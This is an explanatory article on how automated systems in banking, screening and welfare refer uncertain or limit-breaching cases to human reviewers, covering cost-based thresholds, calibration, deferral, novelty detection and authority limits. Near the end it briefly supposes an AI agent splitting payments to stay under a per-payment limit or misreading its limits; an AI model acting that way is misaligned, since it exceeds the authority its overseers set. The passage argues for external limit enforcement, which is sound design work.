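# Human review of exceptions in automated decision systems

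## How an automated system hands cases to people

Banks, insurers, tax offices and online platforms let software decide most routine cases, such as whether to make a payment, settle a claim, accept a tax return or take down a reported post. Most of them have the software pass some cases to an employee to decide. Managers usually call this exception handling or human review, and machine learning researchers call it the reject option.

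An *anomaly* is a case that the system is unable or not allowed to decide alone. In a *referral*, the system sends a case to a person, the *reviewer*, to decide. The *referral rate* is the share of all cases sent to a reviewer, and the *straight-through rate* is the share the system decides alone, so the two rates add up to one.

A hypothetical bank handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 200 (0.2%) are faulty, meaning that the bank should not carry them out as they stand. The account number may belong to a stranger, the customer may have already paid the invoice, or a fraudster may have talked the customer into sending the money. The other 99,800 payments are sound. In this example, "anomaly" means a faulty payment. If the bank refers 1,000 payments a day to people, its referral rate is 1% and its straight-through rate is 99%. Neither rate measures how many of the 200 faulty payments are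 among those referred.

### One payment, from arrival to record

Suppose a customer of this bank sends £2,400 to a builder she has never paid before. The software first runs intake checks to see whether all the fields are filled in, the account number is possible, and the payee's name matches the account. A payment that fails these checks goes back to the sender or to someone who can repair it.

Next come rules and a score. Rules give a yes or a no: the payee is on a sanctions list, the amount is above a limit. The score is a model's estimate, from past payments, of how likely this one is to be faulty. Say it is 0.03. The number means something only if the model has good *calibration*, which is agreement between the error probability a system states and the error rate observed. Of every 1,000 payments that score 0.03, about 30 should turn out faulty. The bank also needs a *threshold*, the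 value of a score, amount or other measure at which a case passes from automatic decision to referral. With a threshold of 0.05 the builder has his money in seconds. With a threshold of 0.02 the payment goes to a person. (Which of the two is better depends on what mistakes and reviews cost.)

A referred payment then waits in a queue. It may wait until the next day even if its *handling time*, the working time a reviewer spends on it, is only ten minutes. The wait depends largely on the reviewers' *utilisation*, the share of their available time that incoming work takes up.

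The law can limit how long a case waits for review. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) covers outgoing payments that a bank suspects result from fraud by someone other than the payer. The bank has until the end of the business day after it receives the order to establish reasonable grounds for suspicion. If it does, it may hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day, but only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or the payee's bank. Once it has established that the payment should go ahead, it must send it, and it may not hold payments for the full four days as a matter of policy. A bank that misses the first deadline, perhaps because nobody has opened the case, can no longer use this power to hold the payment.

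The reviewer rings the customer, who confirms that the builder gave her the account number in person. The reviewer then releases the money. That decision, with any recorded reason, is the *resolution*. The FCA expects firms to record the grounds for suspicion, the length of the delay, the value of the payment, whether it was completed or refused, and whether the firm identified the payer as vulnerable.

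A few hundred such records might show that first payments to builders are nearly always sound, and the bank could then change a rule or retrain its model to stop fewer of them. But the bank learns the correct answers only for the cases people examined, a problem statisticians call *selective labels*. It finds out about a faulty payment that went straight through only if somebody complains. The bank can partly correct for this with a *random check*, in which a person examines a case picked by chance, whatever its score. Old records also become a poor guide because of *drift*, a change over time in the cases or in the people judging them.

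### What the reviewer has to supply

Payments stop for largely unrelated reasons, and it helps to group these by what the reviewer must add before the case can proceed.

Some cases go to a reviewer because the system lacks a fact. A field is empty, two fields disagree, or the sender has typed something that software cannot reliably read, such as an address run together as free text. The reviewer looks the fact up or asks for it, and often does not need to judge whether the payment is honest. Such untidy data is common. Swift, the cooperative whose network carries payment messages between banks, counted unstructured payer addresses in 61.2% of payments in April 2026 and unstructured payee information in 62.9%. It had planned to stop accepting unstructured addresses that November, but in August it postponed the deadline because large parts of the industry could not meet it. A bank's software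 can often process a free-text address, so these figures do not measure how many payments are referred to reviewers, but they suggest that this source of manual repair will continue for a while.

Low confidence is a different trouble. Here the data are complete and still point both ways. In the formal version that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) sets out, a model gives each possible answer $i$ for a case $x$ a probability $\pi_i(x)$. Its confidence is the largest of these,

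$$r(x) = \max_i \pi_i(x),$$

and it declines to answer when $r(x)$ falls below a threshold $t$. Take $t = 0.95$. A payment that the model rates 97% likely to be sound goes through, and one that it rates 80% likely to be sound goes to a person. One that it rates 98% likely to be *faulty* also clears the threshold, so the system would refuse it with no person involved. The invented bank does not allow that. Its software may pay but not refuse, which leaves a single cut-off on the probability of a fault. A reviewer who reads only the fields that the model has already read is in much the same fix as the model. What helps is new evidence, which is why the phone call matters.

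Some cases go to a reviewer because they breach a rule or limit, even though the right decision may be clear. The system may rate a £400,000 transfer as almost certainly sound but lack permission to send it, so a reviewer has to authorise it. Swift's *Payment Optimisation Playbook* describes how threshold-based rules move payments, particularly large ones, from the automated flow into review queues. In some countries the authority lies outside the bank. According to Swift's *Spotlight on speed* (2025), currency controls typically require the receiving bank to get official approval before crediting the money, which may take a day or two. Cases like these will keep needing approval until someone changes the rule, however accurate the model becomes.

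The remaining kind of case is unlike any seen before, and its confidence score can be badly misleading. A model with only the categories "sound" and "faulty" has to divide a probability of one between them, because it has no category for "neither". It may well give "sound" a probability of 0.99 for the first payment of a new type. So the bank needs a separate measure of how much a case differs from the model's training data. The reviewer has to work out what the case is, probably without a procedure, and the answer may have to become a new rule. An unusual payment is also weak evidence of wrongdoing. The FCA treats it only as a basis for further enquiry, since even customers with steady habits sometimes make odd payments.

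Machine learning researchers have concentrated on low confidence and novelty. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys research on models that abstain, dating back to 1970, and distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Missing facts and missing permission depend on how an organisation runs, and a model's scores may not reflect either. The categories also overlap. For example, a very large transfer to a misspelled payee needs both a correction and a signature.

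### Before, by exception, or afterwards

"A person reviews the payments" can describe quite different arrangements.

With approval before the action, a person must agree to each action before it takes effect. Banks used to handle payments this way. A clerk keyed in an order received on paper or by telephone, and a supervisor checked the entry against the original before the payment went out. At the invented bank, reviewers would have to make 100,000 decisions a day, of which 99,800 should be approvals.

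When people review only exceptions, the system carries out every payment except those it refers to a reviewer. Referred payments wait for the reviewer's decision, so the reviewer can stop a bad payment in time only if the system referred it.

In after-the-fact review, all the system's decisions take effect, and people examine some or all of them later. Whether this is good enough depends mostly on whether the organisation can undo a mistake. For example, a bank can refund a wrong fee a week later, but it often cannot recover money that a fraudster has already transferred elsewhere.

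Most organisations mix these. The invented bank reviews exceptions before release, and could add random checks afterwards on the payments that went straight through.

### Taylor's exception principle and straight-through processing

The idea of showing people only the exceptions is older than computers. In *Shop Management*, a paper presented to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1903) described how a big company's manager could end up "swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", convinced that he must initial each one. Under what he called the exception principle, the manager would get only condensed reports that compared results with the past. An assistant would go through these reports first and point out every departure from past averages or standards, both the especially good and the especially bad.

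Taylor did not claim to have invented this. He wrote that it was coming into use in isolated cases, mostly without being recognised as a general principle. Unlike someone reviewing a payment queue, his manager read summaries rather than single transactions, and read them after the work was done. The manager also saw exceptions that were especially good, which automated systems rarely refer. Both arrangements have the same weakness because the reviewer depends on how the exceptions are picked out, a job that has passed from the manager's assistant to software.

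In finance the corresponding goal is straight-through processing. The CPMI, the central banks' committee on payments and market infrastructures, defines it as automated end-to-end processing of trades or payments "without the need for re-keying or reformatting data". This definition concerns typing more than judgement. The SEC (2004), the US securities regulator, reported an industry committee's finding that many firms had to key the same trade by hand into several systems, and that the lack of synchronised data caused errors and discrepancies. The committee expected straight-through processing to reduce both exception items and costs. The industry had first aimed to shorten the time between a trade and its settlement from three business days to one, but in July 2002 it shifted its main effort to straight-through processing because it had concluded that this had to improve first.

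According to SEC figures, in the first half of 2003 institutional customers affirmed only about 23% of roughly 700,000 daily trades on the day of the trade, and 88.5% within two days. The remaining 11% or so either went unaffirmed or were handled outside the main service.

Payments between countries now reach the receiving bank much faster than they used to. Swift's *Unlocking last mile speed in cross-border payments* (2026) reports that 75% of payments on the network arrive within ten minutes, and that around 80% of total processing time comes after that, while the bank processes, checks and credits the money. Human review accounts for only part of that time. Swift's *Spotlight on speed* puts manual processes last of four main causes of delay, behind reporting requirements, currency controls and the lack of round-the-clock systems. Checks for financial crime usually take seconds or minutes,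 and only a small proportion of payments need deeper investigation. Referring payments to a person therefore adds little to the average delay, even if it holds up those few for a long time.

### False referrals and missed anomalies

A system that refers cases can make two kinds of error. A *false referral* is a referred case that the system would have decided correctly. A *missed anomaly* is a case that needed a person but was decided automatically. Legitimate payments above an amount limit are hard to classify, because the system would have decided them correctly but the bank chose not to let it decide them. The following calculation excludes these payments and covers only referrals by score.

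Write $N$ for the number of payments and $p$ for the faulty share. Let $d(t)$ be the share of faulty payments that score at or above the threshold $t$, and $f(t)$ the share of sound payments that do. Then

$$\text{missed anomalies} = Np\,(1 - d(t)), \qquad \text{false referrals} = N(1-p)\,f(t).$$

Lowering $t$ only ever adds payments to the referred pile. Both $d$ and $f$ go up, or at best stay where they are, so missed anomalies fall while false referrals rise. Raising $t$ does the reverse. With assumed but plausible values for $d$ and $f$, the bank's day looks like this:

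| Threshold | $d(t)$ | $f(t)$ | Missed anomalies | False referrals | All referrals | Straight-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 60 | 200 | 340 | 99.7% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 20 | 998 | 1,178 | 98.8% |
| Low | 95% | 3% | 10 | 2,994 | 3,184 | 96.8% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 40 more faulty payments and adds about 20 false referrals for each one. Lowering it another step catches only 10 more and adds about 200 false referrals for each. Even at the middle setting, where the system wrongly stops only 1% of sound payments, 85% of the payments that reach reviewers are sound, because there are 499 sound payments for every faulty one.

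The trade-off exists because some sound payments score higher than some faulty ones, so no threshold can completely separate the two. A better detector can reduce both errors at once. For instance, if the bank starts checking payees' names against their accounts, the system will give higher scores to some faulty payments it used to miss and lower scores to some sound ones it used to flag.

False referrals are also easier to see than missed anomalies. At the middle setting, the 998 false referrals appear in the bank's records within days, as payments that a reviewer held and then released. The 20 missed anomalies leave no such entry, and the bank may not learn of them until a customer complains.

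## Setting the threshold for automatic decisions

The payment to the builder scored 0.03. The bank can use a few costs and error rates to work out whether a reviewer should have looked at it.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the chance that the automatic decision on one particular case is wrong. (In the earlier calculation $p$ stood for the faulty share of all payments; from here on it belongs to a single case.) Let $C$ be the cost of that error, $c$ the cost of a review, and $h$ the chance that the reviewer gets the case wrong. If the software decides, the bank should expect to lose $pC$. If a reviewer decides, the bank pays $c$ for certain and should still expect to lose $hC$ through the reviewer's mistakes. So it should refer the case when

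$$pC > c + hC, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{C} + h.$$

Suppose a review costs \$8, a wrong payment costs \$200, and reviewers get 1% of their cases wrong. Then $c/C$ is 4% and the threshold is 5%. The builder's payment falls below the threshold. Approving it without review has an expected cost of \$6, while reviewing it has an expected cost of \$10, with \$8 for the work and \$2 for the reviewer's possible mistake.

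If a wrong payment costs \$5,000 instead, $c/C$ shrinks to 0.16% and the threshold to 1.16%. The same payment now has an expected cost of \$150 without a review and \$58 with one, so it should go to a person. Raising the stake further barely lowers the threshold, which is still 1.0008% at \$1 million, because $h$ does not shrink as the stake grows. A reviewer who errs once in 100 cases makes decisions worse on average if the software errs only once in 200, however much money is involved.

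This floor depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that a reviewer's mistake costs as much as the software's. At the invented bank it probably doesn't. The software there may only pay, so the one mistake it can make is to pay a faulty payment. A reviewer can also stop a sound one, which might cost only a second phone call and an irritated customer. Let $m$ be the share of faulty payments that reviewers let through, $w$ the share of sound payments that they wrongly stop, and $S$ the cost of a wrongful stop. The same comparison then gives

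$$p > \frac{c + wS}{(1-m)C + wS}.$$

(With $m = w = h$ and $S = C$, this reduces to the simple rule.) If reviewers let through 20% of the faulty payments and stop 1% of the sound ones, and each wrongful stop costs \$20, the threshold for a \$5,000 error is about 0.2%, and it keeps falling as the cost of an error grows. The floor almost disappears when wrongful stops cost so little, even with reviewers who miss one faulty payment in five. It matters most where a wrongful refusal does as much harm as a wrongful approval, as it might with a claim for disability benefit.

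These error rates are invented, so an organisation has to measure its own, for example by giving reviewers cases whose answers it already knows. The rule covers only referral by score. Some cases go to a person whatever $p$ is, because they breach a fixed limit or were selected at random for checking.

The rule is a version of one C. K. Chow published in 1970, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. Chow's machine rejects a case if the chance that its most probable answer is wrong exceeds a threshold $t$, and otherwise gives that answer. The threshold is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. Chow's rule has no separate term for a reviewer's mistakes, so at the bank the cost of a rejection includes them and is $c + hC$. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same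 share of cases. The proof assumes that the machine has the true probabilities, which real models only approximate.

### Approve, refer or decline

A system that can decline payments as well as approve or refer them needs two thresholds, unlike the hypothetical bank, which needs only one. Let $s$ be the chance that a payment is faulty, $A$ the cost of approving a faulty payment, $D$ the cost of declining a sound one, and $R$ the full cost of a referral, including reviewers' mistakes. Approving a payment has an expected cost of $sA$, and declining it has an expected cost of $(1-s)D$. The software should approve when $s$ is below $R/A$, decline when $s$ is above $1 - R/D$, and refer everything in between.

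With $A$ at \$200, $D$ at \$40 and $R$ at \$10, the system approves payments below 5% and declines those above 75%. If a wrongful refusal costs \$400 instead of \$40, the upper threshold rises to 97.5%, and people review nearly all the suspicious payments.

As reviews become more expensive, the middle band narrows from both ends. In the \$40 case, it disappears when a referral costs about \$33. Above that price, the software should decide every payment, even the most doubtful, approving those below 16.7% and declining the rest. An organisation might still want people to review the doubtful ones, but it would need a reason other than these costs.

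Some organisations automate decisions at only one end of the score range. In transaction monitoring, banks check completed payments for signs of money laundering. Software raises alerts, and analysts decide whether to report the customer to the authorities. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* (August 2026) describes a model that estimates how likely each alert is to be a true hit and closes those below a cut-off without an analyst's involvement. The software does not file reports, however high the score.

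### Errors against the straight-through rate

An organisation that is unsure of its costs can still plot how many errors each threshold would produce. It sorts past cases from least to most doubtful, lets the software decide a growing share of them, and counts the errors. At the invented bank, the first few hundred referrals a day prevent most of the errors that human review can catch.

The slope of this curve tells the bank where to stop. Chow showed that if errors are counted as a share of all cases, the slope at any point of the best possible curve equals the threshold $t$ there. In other words, the next case referred would have been wrong with probability $t$. The bank should therefore go on lowering the threshold for as long as each extra referral removes more than $c/C + h$ errors. This is how the simple rule, with $h$ at 1%, values each step:

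| Step | Extra referrals a day | Extra faulty payments caught | Faulty share | Daily gain if an error costs \$200 | Daily gain if an error costs \$5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referrals to high threshold | 340 | 140 | 41% | \$24,600 | \$680,280 |
| High to middle | 838 | 40 | 4.8% | –\$380 | \$151,396 |
| Middle to low | 2,006 | 10 | 0.5% | –\$18,060 | –\$66,348 |

("Caught" here means sent to a reviewer. The gain already allows for the cases that reviewers then get wrong.)

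At \$200 an error, the middle step loses a little money, because 4.8% of the extra referrals are faulty and it needs 5% to break even. The payments with the highest scores in that band are the most likely to be faulty, so the best threshold is probably somewhere within the band. At \$5,000 an error, the middle step is easily worth its cost, but the last step is not.

That last result comes entirely from the floor. If wrongful stops cost only \$20 and reviewers miss 20% of the faulty payments, as in the second version of the rule, the last step *gains* about \$24,000 a day. So whether the bank should review 1,178 or 3,184 payments a day depends on which mistakes its reviewers make and what those mistakes cost. The bank could easily have a precise model of the payments but no figures for the reviewers.

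The curve is also a better way to compare two models than overall accuracy. A model that is less accurate overall may be more accurate on the 98% of cases the bank wants to automate.

### When the stated probabilities are wrong

The cost rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs, so it needs well-calibrated probabilities. To check calibration, the bank can group past payments by score and see what share of each group turned out faulty.

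Suppose the model's estimates are half the true probability. A payment with an 8% chance of being faulty scores 4% and is processed without review, at an expected cost of \$16, when a review would have cost \$10. The bank makes the same mistake with every payment whose true probability lies between 5% and 10%. If the model instead doubles the true probability, a 3% payment scores 6%, and the bank spends \$10 on a review to avoid an expected loss of \$6.

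Errors this regular are easy to fix. If every score is half what it should be, the bank can halve the threshold to 2.5% and refer the right payments. The cases are still in the same order, so the curve of errors against the straight-through rate is unchanged.

Scoring errors are worse when scores are too low for one group of customers and too high for another, because some safer payments then rank above riskier ones and no single threshold can correct that. The Dutch Banking Association lists calibration by subgroup among the remedies, so that a score of 0.7 corresponds to the same observed risk in each group. It presents this as a fairness measure, but under the cost rule such calibration also saves money.

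High stakes make calibration harder to check because they lower the threshold to a range where faults are rare. Among 500 past payments that scored 1%, the bank should expect about five faulty ones, but there could easily be two or eight by chance. The bank therefore cannot tell from such a sample whether the true rate is 0.5% or 1.5%. With a threshold of 1.16%, a payment should be handled automatically at the first rate and sent to review at the second. Selective labels make calibration even harder to check for payments below the threshold.

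### Learning to defer

A single value of $h$ treats reviewers as equally good at every case, though a phone call settles some cases and not others. In *learning to defer*, researchers train a system to send a case to a person where the person will probably do better than the model, by enough to justify the price. In the bank's terms, $p$ and $h$ both depend on the case $x$, and it should refer when

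$$p(x) - h(x) > \frac{c}{C}.$$

Suppose $c/C$ is 4% and two payments each have an 8% chance of being faulty. The simple rule would refer both to a reviewer. A phone call would settle whether the first is faulty, and $h(x)$ is 1%. The gap is 7 percentage points, so the payment goes to a reviewer. The second payer can't be reached, and $h(x)$ is 7%. The gap is only 1 point, so the bank does better to let the payment through than to refer it, though it might do better still to decline it if its software had that option.

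*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general version, in which a case can go to any of several experts, and the model may be one of them. Each expert has a fixed fee, plus a charge if the answer is wrong. If the charge is $C$ for every expert and the fee is $c$ for the reviewer and zero for the software, this is the bank's rule again. Developers can train such a system in two ways. In the two-stage method, they train the model first, then leave it unchanged while they train a separate function that chooses who gets each case. That would suit a bank that already has a model it trusts. In the single-stage method, they train both together, so training can focus the model on the cases it will keep.

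The difficulty is the training data, because standard methods need every expert's answer to every training case. A bank would have to pay reviewers to work through thousands of payments whose right answers it already knew, including many it would never refer to them. DeSalvo and colleagues propose a method that asks at most one expert about each case. In their experiments, it matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert queries, so a bank would still have to pay reviewers, but for fewer answers.

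Reviewers also have limited time. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best policy is still a threshold on the gap between the two. If reviewers are to take 1% of the payments, they should get the 1% on which their advantage over the software is largest. Mathematically, the limit on capacity works like an extra charge per referral, which economists call a shadow price, just high enough to keep the number of referrals within what reviewers can handle. (An organisation can also let that charge rise and fall with the queue.)

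The difference in accuracy between a reviewer and the software on a given type of case matters more than the overall accuracy of either. In one example, on college chemistry questions, a language model with an average accuracy of 32% did better than one with an average of 47%, so it should get some of those questions. Similarly, a reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can still be the right person for certain payments.

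It is less clear how much a bank would gain in practice. Wu and colleagues report consistent gains with human annotators, classifiers and language models, but they compare against random assignment in the same proportions, which is much easier to beat than a threshold on the model's own score. Their main set-up also supplies the correct answer straight after each decision, whereas a bank gets no such answer for most of its payments. If the bank has to estimate $h(x)$ from a few hundred old cases, the simple rule with a rough average may well be as good.

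### Testing just above and just below the line

The cost rule needs a value for $C$, but nobody has a good one for money laundering. The consultancy Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* points out that banks have no schedule of fines to show what a missed case will cost them, so threshold reviews tend to be subjective and informal. Instead, banks test the thresholds they already have.

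A bank might have a rule that raises an alert on any cash deposit above €10,000. In a *below-the-line* test, the bank lowers the figure, say to €9,000, and analysts examine the extra alerts. If some of them should be reported to the authorities, the threshold was probably too high. In an *above-the-line* test, the bank raises the figure, say to €11,000, and examines the alerts that would disappear. If none of them led to a report, the bank may be able to do without them. The same terms apply to models that give scores, where analysts examine a sample of cases from either side of the cut-off.

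These tests still involve an implicit judgment about cost. If analysts review cases with as little as a 0.5% chance of being a true hit, and each takes \$8 of their time, the bank is acting as if a miss costs at least \$1,600, even before allowing for analysts' mistakes. The bank may find it useful to calculate this figure and ask its managers whether they believe it.

Estimating the faulty rate takes a larger sample than one might expect. The invented bank has 2,006 payments a day between its middle and low thresholds, and 10 of them are faulty. A random sample of 200 from that band contains one faulty payment on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Even a sample of 200 with no faulty payments is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a faulty rate as high as 1.5%. The bank would need about 260 payments in a row without a fault to rule out a rate of 1.16%, the threshold for a \$5,000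 error.

Below the low threshold, only 10 of nearly 97,000 payments are faulty, so a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them nine times out of ten. The Dutch Banking Association calls the sample sizes needed to find such cases prohibitive. It suggests that banks examine cases just under the threshold and extrapolate to the rest, but concedes that this method rests on statistical assumptions and needs more work. The main assumption seems to be that risk falls smoothly with the score. Sampling just under the threshold would miss a new type of fraud that the model scores at 0.001.

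The paper also warns that analysts often review sampled cases more quickly than real alerts, perhaps without contacting the client, so their decisions to clear sampled cases may be less reliable. Deloitte adds that a bank trying to keep costs down may be tempted to judge cases below the threshold leniently, because every suspicious one it finds is a reason to hire more analysts. Rules can also overlap, so that moving one rule's threshold changes how much another rule catches.

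Supervisors differ in how much of this they spell out. The CBUAE's *Transaction Monitoring*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, tells institutions with larger transaction volumes to consider both tests. Institutions should try a change on historical or sample data before it takes effect and reassess their thresholds periodically. People who neither built nor use the system should validate it. Under a related passage in the CBUAE rulebook, changes should need approval from senior management, the compliance officer, or the officer responsible for reporting suspected laundering, and institutions should aim to review the whole programme at least once a year.

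American guidance is newer and looser. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other regulators, replaced its 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. It describes comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes and, if they diverge, considering whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. It does not mention above- or below-the-line testing. A bank that ignores the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

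Its definition of a model also leaves out fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. It would probably exclude the €10,000 cash rule, but it would cover a machine-learned score. Generative and agentic AI are out of scope for now. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the OCC, which regulates US national banks. The European Union's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA (2026), has consulted on draft guidelines for transaction monitoring but has not yet published the results.

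### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Line testing only shows which cases lie near a threshold. To find out whether the whole arrangement works better than the one it replaced, an organisation would have to run both side by side, as a Swedish trial of breast screening did with more than 100,000 women.

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a trial at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.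 If the AI failed to produce a result, the examination got the standard double reading.

A person still read every examination, and the threshold determined only whether a second person read it too. The straight-through rate was therefore zero, and the design could save at most about half of the readings.

The score ranked examinations rather than giving a probability of cancer. The system was meant to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10. A clinic that sets a threshold on a ranking can roughly predict its workload, but it can't apply the cost rule directly.

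It was harder to measure what the single readers missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are close to what this reference calls missed anomalies.

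| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. For interval cancers, the ratio between the two groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, but it did not establish that interval cancers became rarer.

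The extra cancers are also hard to attribute to the threshold, because sending fewer examinations to a second reader should not by itself find more of them. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more, and radiologists were told to look at these marks after their own reading. They could see the risk score throughout. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists more alert on high-risk examinations and less ready to recall women on low-risk ones. MASAI therefore tested the triage, the marks and the visible scores together, and a bank that copied only the triage could not count on the same gain. The trial also used a single AI product and a single make of mammography machine, in a programme that already recalled few women.

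The trial came close to having an upper threshold for automatic recall at the top of the scale. The system flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. If the software had made the decision alone, about 400 women would have come back for tests in addition to the 1,110 who did.

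## Cases sent to a person whatever the score

The cost rule, which compares the chance of an error with the price of a review, is only as reliable as the score it uses. The score means very little for payments unlike any in the training data. Other payments may have an accurate score, but a limit or a law still requires a person to review them. To find out what its score misses, a bank also has to have people examine some unflagged payments.

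### Confidence about unfamiliar cases

Suppose the bank's model learned from customers who had paid the same payee up to eight times before, and that in those data each earlier payment made a fault less likely. With $k$ earlier payments, a simple model might put the chance $s$ of a fault at

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = -3.5 - 0.5k.$$

A first payment, such as the one to the builder, scores about 0.03, and a ninth scores about 0.0006. Suppose a fraudster persuades a customer to send twenty payments of £1 and then asks for £5,000. The formula gives the large payment a score of about one in 730,000, because the model has no data on payees with twenty earlier payments and extends a line that fitted the first eight.

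More complicated models do this too. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that in a common type of neural network, confidence approaches 100% as a case moves away from the training data in almost any direction. The bank can't detect the problem by checking calibration, because it checks calibration on past payments, which include none of the new kind.

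### Novelty detection step by step

To measure how unfamiliar a payment is, the bank first chooses what to compare. It can use the payment's own details, such as its amount and destination, or the internal values that the model computes from them. It then records what past payments looked like, including how the measures vary together. If $\mu$ is the average past payment and $\Sigma$ the table of variances and covariances, a common measure of how far a new payment $x$ lies from the rest is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

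$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

With just two measures, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, this becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Let $z_1$ be the amount of the payment and $z_2$ the customer's usual monthly spending, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are two standard deviations above average, $D^2$ is 4.4. If the payment is two above but the customer's spending is two below, $D^2$ rises to 40 because the combination is unusual, even though neither value is remarkable alone.

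Next the bank needs a cut-off for $D^2$. It can take some ordinary payments that it kept out of the training data and find the value that only one in a thousand exceeds. This is better than calculating the cut-off from a bell curve, which real payments rarely follow. If both measures did follow one, the cut-off would be 13.8, and the second payment would stand out clearly. With the cut-off taken from the held-out payments, novelty detection sends about 100 payments a day to reviewers, in addition to those referred by score.

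Finally, the software has to send any payment above the cut-off to a person, even if the payment's fault score is one in 730,000.

The bank can also measure the distance by comparing a payment with its closest matches among past payments, which works better when ordinary payments fall into several distinct groups, such as salaries, rent and card bills. Or it can train a model to estimate how common a payment is. It chooses a cut-off the same way whichever method it uses.

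### What novelty detection misses

A detector flags odd but harmless payments and misses faulty ones that look ordinary. For example, if a fraudster persuades a customer to pay a fake builder, the payment data looks like that of any other first payment to a builder, even if the trick is new.

A detector that uses the model's internal values has a further weakness. In training, the model learns to keep whatever separates sound payments from faulty ones, and it may discard the details that make a new case unusual. Li, Lu, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the picture contains a feature that separates the two animals. Li and colleagues argue that methods based on uncertainty confuse ambiguous cases with unfamiliar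 ones, and that methods based on internal values confuse distance between those values with unfamiliarity. Larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers did not remove the problem.

Estimating how common a case is can also fail. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa, Teh and colleagues (2019) trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the photographs. A bank that relied on such a model could fail to send a whole new type of payment for review because the payments happened to be simple.

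A bank should test its detector on the kinds of new cases it worries about. It could leave one known type of fraud out of the training data and count how many examples of that type the detector catches. This gives a rough idea at best, since the next new type may resemble ordinary payments more closely than the omitted type did.

Some systems have no way to send a case to a person, however unusual it is. In the TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, rejects the common assumption that a system will hand over control when it meets an atypical case. The supervisor says that systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities, because designers did not foresee every situation. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if nobody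 built a mechanism for stopping and passing the case on.

The supervisor proposes that the system check whether the conditions for doing its task reliably hold. In the supervisor's example, software that decides on welfare benefits should alert an official when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared, or when a claimant has hardship that no document shows. The first case is easy to turn into a rule, but the second is much harder because the software's data contains no evidence of the hardship. Claimants would probably need a way to ask for a person to review their case, such as a box on the form.

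### Limits by amount, action and reversibility

An authority limit fixes what software may do alone, and it applies however good the score looks.

The usual rule is that a person reviews every payment above a certain amount. In principle the cost rule already covers large payments, because its threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If a bank would lose the whole of a faulty \$400,000 payment and a review costs \$8, then, ignoring reviewers' mistakes, a review is worth its cost once the chance of a fault exceeds 0.002%, or one in 50,000. But the bank can't tell whether its model is accurate to that degree. It would need to see about 150,000 similar payments without a single fault, and few banks have that many. A fixed limit doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, and it costs little as long as payments above it are rare.

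An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, needs limits per payee and per day as well as per payment. With only a limit of \$10,000 per payment, an agent could send 40 payments of \$9,900, a total of \$396,000, without a person approving any of them. Another program has to enforce the limits, because an agent that misreads its instructions may misread its limits too.

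Some actions are risky though they move no money. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details to those of a fraudster, every later payment to that supplier goes astray, and each one looks routine. A company might set its invoice agent limits like these (the figures are invented):

| Action | Reversible? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Yes, at almost no cost | Software |
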